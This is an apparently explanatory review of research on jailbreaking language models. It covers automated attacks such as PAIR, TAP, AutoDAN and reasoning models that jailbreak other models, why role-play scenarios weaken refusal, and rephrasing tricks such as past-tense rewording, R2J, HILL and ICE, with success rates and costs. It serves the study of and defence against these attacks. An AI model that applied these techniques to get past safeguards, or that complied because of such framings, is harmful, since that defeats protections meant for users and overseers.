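The search stops after ten rounds. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests on 50 requests against GPT-4-Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% and PAIR on 44%. TAP also used about half as many queries.

AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, starts from human-written jailbreaks and has a language model reword some of them. Like GCG, it scores each version by how likely the target model is to begin its reply agreeably, so it needs more access to that model than PAIR does. *AutoDAN* (2023) lists two limitations: computing time, and poor results on Llama 2 when a strong system prompt protects the model.

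AutoDAN-Turbo is a different method from AutoDAN. Like PAIR, it uses an attacker model and a judge, but it also keeps a library of strategies. When one attempt scores higher than an earlier one, another model summarises what changed and adds the summary to the library. On later requests, the attacker looks up strategies that worked after similar replies from the target, whereas PAIR carries nothing over from one request to the next. The library only becomes useful after a long period of practice attacks.

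### What replaces the human labour

Automation's most visible new requirement is queries to the target model. PAIR needed an average of 10 queries for each success on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4, while GCG used about 256,000 on Vicuna. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR averaged 34 seconds and less than three cents on Vicuna, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor.

These query averages leave out failed searches, so they understate how many queries PAIR needs on harder targets. PAIR succeeded on 48 of 100 requests to GPT-4. If each of the 52 failures used the full 90 queries, the whole run took about 5,800 queries, or 120 per success. On Llama 2, where only four requests succeeded, the same calculation gives about 2,200 per success. That is still far below GCG's total, but a provider could notice an account that sent thousands of variations on refused requests.

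Automated attacks also need computation beyond the queries to the target. For each new prompt, TAP runs the attacker once and the evaluator once to check relevance, then runs the evaluator again if the target answers. The choice of attacker also affects the success rate. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, but on only 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a worse attacker, and that it was easier to make open models follow the required output format.

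If the judge misses a success, the attacker keeps changing a prompt that already works, and if it wrongly reports one, the search stops too early. Llama Guard, PAIR's judge, has a 7% false-alarm rate. If its errors were independent, ten failed attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one false success. The real chance is probably lower, since many failures are plain refusals that a judge can easily recognise. But a search that uses the same judge to decide when to stop and to report the final result may partly be finding responses the judge gets wrong. Chu and colleagues raise this problem and use a separate judge for their comparison.

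Repeated rewriting can also change what the prompt asks for, a problem called semantic drift. An attacker trying to get instructions for a paper aeroplane might, after several refusals, ask about the history of aviation. The target answers, but the answer doesn't help the attacker. TAP's relevance check is meant to filter out such prompts. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed it, TAP's success rate on GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 72%, and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. They explain that irrelevant prompts can fill all ten places in the next round and push out the relevant ones. The success rate fell by only six of the 50 requests, so the increase in queries is stronger evidence that drift is common.

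PAIR still depends on some human writing. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker, each based on a different kind of persuasion and containing example prompts with explanations of why they might work. One set produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks found on Vicuna. In a separate test, removing the examples lowered PAIR's success rate from 93% to 76%. For models that resist PAIR, such as Llama 2 and Claude, the researchers say more manual work on the instructions may be needed.

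### Cost and success compared

Chu and colleagues ran the main methods on the same questions and used one judge for all of them. They allowed up to 50 changes to each prompt, but gave GCG 500 steps because its steps are much smaller. AutoDAN and GCG could not run on closed models in their tests, so the averages below cover only the five open models on which every method ran. Time per question is the total running time divided by the 160 questions.

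| Method | Feedback used | Starts from a human-written jailbreak | Success rate | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | No | 40% | None |
| Best of three human-written prompts | None | Yes | 41% | Close to 0 |
| PAIR | Replies and judge's verdicts | No | 53% | 4.9 |
| TAP | Replies and evaluator's scores | No | 57% | 5.3 |
| GCG | Gradients | No | 57% | 13.5 |
| AutoDAN | Output probabilities | Yes | 70% | 4.4 |

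PAIR and TAP matched or came close to GCG's success rate in less than half the time, without access to the model's weights. AutoDAN did better than all three, but it had the advantage of starting from prompts that people had already tested. The times are approximate because several methods relied on outside services whose speed varied.

The models already answered 40% of these questions when asked directly. An attack can raise the success rate on questions a model refuses but lower it on questions the model would otherwise answer. On Llama 3.1, PAIR raised success on questions about illegal activities from 0% to 50%, but lowered it from 100% to 73% on questions about using AI without disclosing it. Its overall gain on that model was only two percentage points, despite the large effect on the more serious questions.

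TAP's advantage over PAIR also looks less certain than it did in 2023. The two had almost equal success rates across Chu and colleagues' nine models, at 65% and 64%. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer targets, and on Qwen3.5-9B PAIR succeeded on 49.3% of requests and TAP on 28.2%. A method the paper labels AutoDAN-T, apparently AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 2.0%. This suggests that the success of strategy libraries is hard to reproduce under a different setup, but one poor result can't show that they don't work, since they depend heavily on how much practice the attacker has had.

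Automated attacks that write new prompts seem to stay effective longer than prompts that people share. Chu and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. After an update to GPT-3.5 in February, every attack they tested except PAIR became less effective, and the human-written prompts largely stopped working. PAIR writes new prompts, so it has no fixed text for a developer to recognise.

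But a PAIR prompt is also less useful to anyone else, because it is tailored to one request and one target model. When Chu and colleagues tried PAIR prompts made for Vicuna on the other eight models, the prompts succeeded 40% of the time, no better than direct questions. An attacker who wants PAIR's usual success rate on another model has to run another search.

### Reasoning models as attackers

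PAIR's attackers were ordinary chat models working inside a program that managed each attempt. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before replying, can plan a whole conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them a harmful request and one set of instructions, then let each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without further help. Unlike PAIR's targets, these targets received the earlier turns along with each new message, so the attacker could build up to its request gradually.

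The researchers used xAI's Grok 3 to generate 70 requests, which they checked by hand. Three models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they sometimes scored their own replies. The headline attack success rate (ASR) is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted towards this rate if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded, so each request had up to 360 chances.

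Success depended heavily on both the attacking model and the target. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to comply fully on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave in to at least one attacker on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61.43%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%. When the researchers gave the requests to the targets directly, no target complied fully with more than about 4% of them.

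Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and needs no expertise, and that better reasoning makes models better at undermining each other's safeguards. Their results support the first claim for the weaker targets, since nobody had to write or revise prompts during the attacks. The experiment does not establish the second claim, because it compared the attacks with direct requests but not with a non-reasoning model given the same instructions and ten turns. The gain could have come from the instructions or the longer conversation, and Qwen3's failures show that the ability to reason was not enough.

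The instructions also contained a good deal of human knowledge. They listed tactics to try and explained how to respond to refusals, and the researchers had refined them through extensive testing. The attackers mostly used the listed tactics and rarely devised others. People no longer need to write each jailbreak by hand, but in this study they still supplied most of the ideas. They did so only once for all 70 requests and all nine targets, so each additional attack takes very little human effort.

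More recent evidence also suggests that language models find it harder to invent good scenarios than to write prompts around them. Peng and colleagues had a language model propose scenarios and added them to six existing attacks on Qwen3.5-9B. One attack improved by 11.5 percentage points, PAIR got worse by 11.6, and the average across all six fell slightly.

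## Why does placing a request in a scenario weaken refusal?

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2023. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a scenario can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than pre-training, so a model may be able to process a request in an unusual context without having learned to refuse it there. Studies of hidden states later found that a model can represent a request as harmful internally and still answer it inside a scenario. How much a scenario weakens refusal depends heavily on the model and the rest of the prompt.

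### What the two explanations predict

Suppose a developer had trained a model to refuse questions about paper aeroplanes, and a user asked it for a scene in which a grandfather teaches a child to fold one. Training penalises models for refusing instructions that look harmless, such as writing a scene. Once the scene has begun, a sudden refusal would also be an unlikely continuation. If competing objectives are the cause, even an ordinary scenario can work, provided it makes refusal look like a failure at something else that training rewards.

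Wei and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4 how to begin its reply. It answered 7 of 32 harmful requests when told to start with an agreeable opening, and 2 when told to start with a bare greeting. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the content of the opening mattered as well as the instruction to use it. The researchers argue that larger models won't remove this conflict because it lies in the training objective, which can penalize moving too far from the pre-trained model even during safety training. In two models with about seven billion parameters, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces a similar conflict to separate attention heads for continuing text and for refusing, but it leaves role-play for later work.

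Mismatched generalisation predicts that a context will weaken refusal if the model understands it but safety training didn't cover it. More capable models should therefore be vulnerable in more contexts. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

If the same explanation holds, safety training on a scenario should restore refusal there. Claude v1.3 seems to be an example. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play prompts, so it had apparently learned to reject the format rather than recognize harm. GPT-3.5 later did something similar when it refused to add 1 and 1 inside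 a known jailbreak. For every harmful request, at least one of the other attacks still worked on Claude.

Many scenarios fit both explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's aim of being helpful. Such claims might also be rare in safety training data. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of the closed models they tested, so their evidence for either explanation is indirect.

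*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a case that fits competing objectives better. After further training on harmless reasoning tasks, some reasoning models generate the scenario themselves. One identified a request about stealing credit card details as a problem, then attributed it to security work and complied. The request contained no scenario, so an unfamiliar context in the prompt can't explain the failure. However, the extra training may simply have weakened refusal, in which case the security purpose was a rationalisation and not the cause.

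### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness can vary separately from its refusal. A scenario could therefore weaken refusal without hiding the harm from the model, in which case the signs of harmfulness should remain. They identified a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the last formatting token before the reply. They asked models whether various harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

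A reader of their summary objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. Their test is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about what the refusal direction represents.

Attacks differ in whether they suppress the refusal signal, the harmfulness signal or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two signals in successful jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. A persona suppressed only the refusal signal, PAIR's rewritten prompts suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and a request disguised as code suppressed both. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with any account in which the refusal signal decides the outcome, because the model complied even though that signal was active before it began to reply.

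In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) followed the signals through four role-play prompts. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and placed both inside the same role-play. Across four open models, role-play lowered average refusal rates from a range of 41.0–99.4% to a range of 0–10.4%.

To see what remained of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, they computed:

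retained contrast = ⟨δ, r⟩ ÷ ‖r‖²

Here r is the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests when asked plainly, and δ is the same difference inside the role-play. A score of 1 means the distinction is as strong along the direction of r as it was for plain requests, and 0 means it is absent along that direction. When the role-play defeated refusal, the score in the later layers of three models was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request itself, but only between 0.09 and 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply.

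When the model still refused, the score at those tokens was between 0.26 and 0.30. The distinction weakened in both cases, but more when the jailbreak worked. The comparison's one flaw is that, on most models, the plain prompts included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. However, Gemma 2, which accepts no system message, showed the same pattern.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested what causes the effect by changing the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced these outputs with those from the same prompt without its scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. Copying the heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the one without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points. The three heads clearly contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

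Mismatched generalisation is still a possible explanation. Pre-training could teach a model to recognise harm in almost any context, while safety training teaches it to act on that recognition in only some. This would produce the same pattern inside the model, with a strong signal at the request and a weak one where the reply begins.

### Steering along a scenario's direction

Peng and colleagues asked a more specific question in July 2026: does a scenario's own internal representation lower refusal? They took 200 HarmBench requests and ran each through Llama-3.1-8B twice, once plainly and once inside a scenario. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the user's message, at layer 27, and calculated:

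scenario direction = mean of (hidden state with scenario − hidden state without it)

They measured refusal separately, using a linear classifier trained on 2,800 examples of refusals and other responses. The classifier uses the model's final layer just before the reply to compute a refusal score, where a higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse. They then added a scenario's direction to the hidden states of plain requests and checked whether the score fell. The words of the request stayed the same, so any change had to come from the added direction.

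The test used 50 requests that the model was strongly inclined to refuse, with an average score of 9.4. The paper lists only scenario directions that lowered this score, so the list can't show whether scenarios generally do. The 12 listed directions lowered it by between 0.04 and 11.9, and two moved the average below zero, to the classifier's non-refusal side. The paper reports no comparison with random directions.

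Random directions can weaken refusal too. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the hidden states of models that had refused every request in a set of 100. On average, 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses became harmful. Disturbing the hidden states probably explains some of the effect of scenario directions, but not most of it. Peng and colleagues scaled every direction to the same length, so the 12 scenarios should have had similar effects if disturbance alone were responsible.

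A scenario's direction might instead lower refusal because it already contains some of the refusal direction, reversed. The model is less inclined to refuse the prompts with scenarios, so subtracting the plain prompts from them would also capture that difference. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found this kind of overlap in directions for traits such as sycophancy. In five of six models, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much a trait's direction changed the success of one simple attack. Removing the overlapping part reduced the effect. Peng and colleagues don't report the equivalent test for scenarios.

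A scenario might also weaken refusal without this overlap. Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions for harmless concepts could defeat refusal despite having almost no overlap with the refusal direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) treats a persona as a separate problem. Strengthening the refusal direction cut the success rate of ordinary fictional framing to 16.5%, but role-play resisted this because the persona kept pulling the reply back as the model wrote. Suppressing only the persona's direction left role-play's success rate at 79.5%, while doing both lowered it to 17.5%. However, the paper argues that a second direction is needed mainly in models that, unlike Llama, don't use the transformer architecture.

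### Finding scenarios and measuring their interaction

Peng and colleagues then reversed the procedure and looked for concepts that lower refusal, so they could build scenarios from them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 65,536 directions, at most 64 of which could be active for any token. Ideally, each direction stands for a concept a person could recognise.

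The researchers added each concept to 5,000 harmful requests, at a strength typical of its weaker appearances in ordinary text, and called the average change in the refusal score Δ. Most concepts changed the score by well under 1%, and the researchers kept the 0.1% of concepts that lowered it most. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the passages in which each of these concepts was most active and wrote a scenario meant to evoke it. The researchers kept a scenario only if its concept ranked among the 1,000 most active when the target model read the scenario.

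Two concepts may have a larger effect together than their separate effects suggest. To measure this, the researchers added both at once and calculated:

Γ = (change in refusal score with both) − Δ₁ − Δ₂

If one concept lowers the score by 1, another lowers it by 2, and both together lower it by 5, then Γ is −5 + 1 + 2 = −2. A negative value means the pair suppresses refusal more than the two separate effects added together. Zero means the effects add up, and a positive value means they partly cancel.

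For each of three open models, the researchers wrote ten combined scenarios from pairs with strongly negative values and used them in PAIR and in Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. On the first query, these combinations beat the best alternative by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points in all six settings. The alternatives included random pairs and pairs chosen by adding their separate effects. The combinations mostly helped the attacks succeed sooner. In one case on Llama, combining two scenarios raised PAIR's first-turn success by 28 percentage points but its final success by only two, because the final rate was already close to 100%.

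Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar interaction in the models' behaviour. Their role-play prompts ended with instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Adding a scenario to those instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Each had a smaller effect alone. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, because a model that refuses a scenario with no task attached leaves little undone.

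### How much the scenarios help

Peng and colleagues added their scenarios to six existing attacks on each open model. As a control, they added scenarios that Gemini wrote without information about the model's concepts. The largest average gain, 18.2 percentage points, came on Llama-3.1-8B with GuidedBench, a set of 200 harmful requests. Gemini's scenarios gained 12.9 points there, so choosing scenarios by concept added about five points. DeepInception, which relies on a fixed fictional template, accounted for much of the 18.2-point average, rising from 33.3% to 84.5%. The other five attacks gained 11.5 points on average.

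On Qwen3.5-9B, the generic scenarios slightly lowered average success, while the concept-based ones raised it by 4.4 points on GuidedBench and 2.8 on HarmBench. On Ministral-3-8B, each kind raised it by two points on HarmBench. Most attacks on that model already succeeded more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

The scenarios were also tested on three commercial models from 2025. They had been found using only the open models, so this tested whether they transfer to other models. The table gives attack success rates for PAIR and TAP.

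| Scenarios added | GPT-5: PAIR | GPT-5: TAP | Claude Haiku 4.5: PAIR | Claude Haiku 4.5: TAP | Gemini 3 Flash: PAIR | Gemini 3 Flash: TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.0% | 75.5% | 62.5% | 74.5% | 64.0% |
| Generic, written by Gemini | 15.0% | 6.0% | 68.0% | 35.5% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| Found on Qwen | 10.0% | 14.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| Found on Llama | 15.5% | 12.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 72.5% |
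| Found on Ministral | 49.0% | 22.0% | 81.5% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 56.5% |

Generic scenarios lowered success on all three models with both attacks, so adding a scenario doesn't always weaken refusal, and a poor one can hinder an attack that was working. Peng and colleagues suggest that different families of models share some weaknesses. The results for Claude and Gemini support this, since success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. On GPT-5, however, only one of the three scenario sets helped. That set more than doubled PAIR's success, to 49.0%, while the set found on Qwen cut it by more than half, to 10.0%. An attacker would have to try several sets to find one that worked.

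### Does suppressing refusal explain the gains?

If scenarios work by activating concepts that suppress refusal, scenarios built from other concepts should do worse. Peng and colleagues tested this on the three open models, using all six attacks and both sets of requests. The results followed the predicted order, but the gaps were small. Scenarios built from refusal-suppressing concepts had an average success rate of 72.6%, compared with 69.4% for concepts with almost no effect and 68.0% for concepts that promoted refusal.

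Without added scenarios, the attacks averaged a 64.7% success rate across the same 36 combinations of model, attack and request set. Scenarios built from concepts that should have strengthened refusal still raised success by about three points, compared with about eight for the best group. Generic scenarios averaged 69.4%, the same as scenarios built from neutral concepts. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the attacker more varied material, and a smaller part from the concepts' measured effect on refusal.

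The test may understate that effect because a concept can change when it is turned into a prompt. Gemini has to infer the concept's meaning, the finished scenario activates many other concepts, and the attacker chooses which scenarios to use for each request. Steering isolates the concept better but doesn't show how a written scenario will perform.

Peng and colleagues also chose how many scenarios to give the attacker, from 10 to 50, using the same two sets of requests on which they reported the results. This can inflate success rates, although they did the same for the generic scenarios. The number made little difference on Llama and Ministral and somewhat more on Qwen. As a further check, they chose the number using 50 requests from a different set, XSTest, and tested it on 50 from GuidedBench. The concept-based scenarios succeeded 92.7% of the time and the generic ones 86.0%. However,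 they ran each attack only once in this check and had used those 50 GuidedBench requests in earlier experiments.

Scenarios found by trial and error worked about as well. The researchers had a language model write 512 scenarios and kept those that worked best on 5,000 requests. On Llama, these averaged 91.3% on GuidedBench and 93.7% on HarmBench, against 92.2% and 93.3% for the scenarios found from concepts. Using internal signals mainly saved processor time, taking an estimated 61 hours instead of 1,061.

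### Why the same scenario affects models differently

Differences between models were much larger than differences between sets of scenarios. On GuidedBench, without any added scenarios, AutoDAN-Turbo had a success rate of 2.0% on Qwen3.5-9B and 94.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the two models refused plain requests at similar rates, 96% for Llama and 100% for Qwen. Inside the models, adding a single concept could lower Llama's refusal score by up to about 30%, but Qwen's by only about 2%.

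Pre-training may explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues also tested the plain requests on each model's base version, before instruction and safety training. Qwen's base version refused 97.5% of them, Llama's 47.5% and Ministral's 29.5%. Developers can filter pre-training data or add examples of safe behaviour to it. Because this data is so broad, a model that learns to refuse from it should have fewer contexts in which it understands a request but hasn't learned to refuse. In 2023, Wei and colleagues suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might require building in human values from pre-training onwards.

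Comparing three models from different developers can't confirm that explanation, because the models differ in many other ways. Qwen also didn't resist every kind of attack. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns and revises the plan as the target replies, succeeded against it on 70.5% of the same requests without any added scenarios.

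## How does rephrasing hide intent, and what meaning does it lose?

A scenario puts a request in an invented context, whereas rephrasing changes the request itself. A rewording can avoid the words a filter blocks, take a grammatical form the model hasn't learned to refuse, or make the question seem to have a different purpose. Any of these can get an answer from a model that would refuse the original. But hiding the intent can also remove the harmful part of the request, which makes the answer useless to the attacker. Defending against rephrasing is also difficult, because a model that refuses every question that might be a disguised attack will also refuse people who sincerely want to learn.

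### Words, form and purpose

Suppose again that a developer has trained a model to refuse the question "How do I fold a paper aeroplane?" A user could avoid the obvious words by asking how to crease a sheet so that it glides, or keep the words and change the grammar by asking how people folded paper aeroplanes. The user could also ask, as a student of flight, what keeps a folded paper wing in the air. The first two questions invite nearly the same answer as the original, but a good answer to the third might explain lift without describing how to fold the plane.

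A change of form can weaken refusal even when it loses no meaning. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, tested this with a code that swaps each letter for another, so anyone with the key can recover the exact text. They taught models to read the code, then gave them encoded versions of ordinary test questions and harmful requests. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the change in GPT-4.1 mini's score from plain English to code ranged from a ten-point drop to a five-point gain. Its rate of unsafe responses rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Its fine-tuning data included some harmful examples in code, which may have weakened refusal directly. But Gemini 3 Flash learned the code only from examples in the prompt, and its rate still rose from 2.3% to 43.0%.

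Most rewordings change several things at once. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) recasts requests as verse, which affects vocabulary as well as form. Across 25 models, hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and automatic conversions about 43%.

In *Friend or Foe*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) made small grammatical changes to harmful requests and asked four models whether the user wanted to do something harmful, learn about the subject, or defend against the harm. The models chose the harmful purpose for at least 99% of the original requests but for no more than 6% of the reworded ones, nearly all of which they attributed to general curiosity. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that PAIR's rewritten prompts suppress a model's internal signal of harmfulness, whereas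 a persona leaves it intact.

Rephrasing removes the wording that distinguished someone planning a crime from someone curious about it. Ding and colleagues call the models' answers a misinterpretation, but that seems unfair, since many people would read the reworded questions the same way.

### The past-tense gap

The best-known way to change a request's form is to change its tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 57% with the first version alone and 88% with up to 20 versions.

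Rewording requests into the future tense also worked, but less well. Its success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense reached 53%. The past-tense attack was less effective on subjects such as harassment, perhaps because the requests still contained words that revealed their intent. It was also less effective for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event.

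The researchers suspect that safety training contained few refusals of past-tense questions, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation. They tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals. When these made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate on 50 other requests fell from 74% to zero. A developer who knew about the gap could therefore close it, though the fine-tuned model also refused harmless requests more often.

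Rephrasing requests in the past tense still worked on models released over the following year. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, complied with 84% and 78% of the requests, although their answers were often less specific. In November 2025, Ding and colleagues tried one past-tense version of each request on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It succeeded between 45% and 72% of the time, depending on the model and request set, compared with at most 4% for direct requests.

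The gap has also appeared in image generators. According to *PAST2HARM* (2026), past-tense prompts alone succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini Nano Banana Pro and 41% on GPT-Image-2 at the largest attack budget. These products use different safeguards from chat models, so we can't infer from this result how the latest chat models would respond.

### Three ways to automate rewording

*Rewrite to Jailbreak* (R2J; Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker model, initially Llama-3-8B, to reword requests. The attacker wrote new versions of each request, and a judge scored every version for the harmfulness of the target's reply and for its similarity to the original. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the highest-scoring versions and repeated the process for 20 rounds.

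On AdvBench, R2J succeeded on 86.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75.4% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 62.5% and 25.4% for PAIR. On three other request sets, CatQA, DangerousQA and HEx-PHI, R2J's success rates were between 83% and 98%. The trained attacker also worked on models it hadn't been trained against, succeeding about 85% of the time on GPT-4o with an average of 11 or 12 queries. Its rewordings used fewer blunt words for wrongdoing and more tentative words, and the average word length rose from 5.3 to 6.1 letters.

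R2J's prompts are about as long and as probable as the original requests, so a perplexity filter has nothing unusual to detect. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model read it lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 86.5% to 86.2%. Random deletion of tokens, the best of the three defences the researchers compared, lowered it to 73.9%. Paraphrasing fails because it preserves meaning, and Pratap and colleagues found that it can even help a fluent attack slightly.

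HILL mainly changes a request's apparent purpose, turning a command into questions a curious student might ask. For the aeroplane, the student might ask what its parts are and how its shape affects its flight. In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested HILL with 50 AdvBench requests on 22 models, using one prompt per request. Its average success rate was 75%, ranging from 18% on OpenAI's o3 to 98% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it had the highest or joint-highest rate on 17 of the models. Its prompts averaged 25 words. PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, averaged 69% with prompts of about 81 words.

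Changing the reason given for asking made little difference to HILL's success, and leaving it out sometimes worked just as well. The form of the questions therefore seems to matter more than any claim about who is asking.

More recent models may resist this kind of attack better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested one-shot persuasive rewriting, which succeeded in 3.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. In Luo and colleagues' tests, PAP had succeeded on 62% of requests to Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and standards of success, and the newer one required four of five judges to agree. The attack also succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, so newer versions don't always resist rewording better.

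ICE, the attack presented in *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025), hides the request instead of softening it. In a single query, it splits the request into pieces, mixes in related words and presents the reassembly as a reasoning exercise. With GPT-4o as the judge, ICE succeeded on 72.6% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4, 83.2% to Claude 2 and 63.0% to Llama 2. ReNeLLM, with up to 20 queries, reached 58.9%, 69.6% and 51.2% on the same models, respectively.

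The ICE paper also includes a set of 319 harmful questions drawn from Reddit discussions and AdvBench. Human experts counted 75% of GPT-4o's replies to these as successes, while the automatic check counted 98%. The paper discusses defences against ICE but doesn't test any, and it leaves open whether the attack works on reasoning models, which might detect the assembled request's meaning before answering.

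### When hiding the intent removes the harm

R2J contains an example of semantic drift. One of its original requests was for a fake news story that would spread misinformation and cause panic. The attacker's milder version led Gemini to write that park rangers had heard a mysterious hum coming from giant sequoias. The paper presents this as a harmful response, but the story, though invented, seems unlikely to cause much panic. Gemini complied with the reworded request, but the rewording had removed most of what made the original dangerous.

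The meaning is most likely to drift when a rewording replaces the request with a broader one. A question about how a thing works has many good answers, and only some would help a person do it. The attacker can ask for more detail, but each added detail makes the original purpose easier to recognise. GPT-4 rated the practical detail of HILL's successful replies at 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over the 12 most susceptible models, compared with 1.20 for PAP's.

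Methods such as ICE avoid this kind of loss by relying on the model to recover the original request. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues asked models to restore disguised toxic passages, and incomplete restoration accounted for 93% of GPT-3.5's failures. In *ICO* (2026), the attacker replaces a harmful word with a placeholder and supplies context from which the model can infer the word. Across four target models, attacks tended to succeed more often when the context made the hidden meaning easier to recover.

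A rephrased request can get past the safeguard while the model still understands what the user wants and answers it. In that case, the attacker hasn't had to give up any of the request's meaning. This is a more serious failure than answering a question that rephrasing has made harmless.

Disguising a request can make the answer worse even when the model can recover the request's meaning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that many attacks using ciphers or less common languages produced much poorer answers than their low refusal rates would suggest, probably because the models struggled to work in those forms. More capable models would struggle less, so an attack that now gets a nonsensical answer instead of a refusal could become useful later.

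### How studies check that the meaning survives

One check converts the original and reworded requests into vectors, called embeddings, and measures the angle between them. Texts with similar meanings usually have vectors that point in similar directions, but so do many texts that only share a subject. A question about folding a paper aeroplane and one about the history of paper aeroplanes may score as similar, though they need different answers. The check can also reject a disguise such as ICE's, because the scrambled text looks unlike the original even if the model can restore it perfectly.

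A language model can compare the two requests more directly. R2J's judge rates their similarity from 1 to 5, and the researchers count an attack as a failure if the score is below 3. They checked the judge against five human experts on 50 samples using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.70 for the full similarity scale and 0.80 for whether a pair scored at least 3. This good agreement shows only that people and the model apply the scale similarly. The scale is lenient, since a score of 3 means the requests have some elements in common and suggest related tasks.

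R2J's other check, a judge that scores how harmful a reply is, doesn't make up for this because the judge is given the reworded request instead of the original. A reply can therefore get the highest score for fulfilling a milder request, and that request can pass the similarity check because it is on a related task.

Human raters can notice changes that a similarity score misses. For HILL, a language model first explained whether an answer to each reworded prompt would satisfy the original request, and people then reviewed the prompts. The researchers also reviewed the prompts from rival methods and counted those that obviously departed from the original intent as failures. But a reviewer has to imagine a complete answer to each prompt, and the target model may give a vaguer one.

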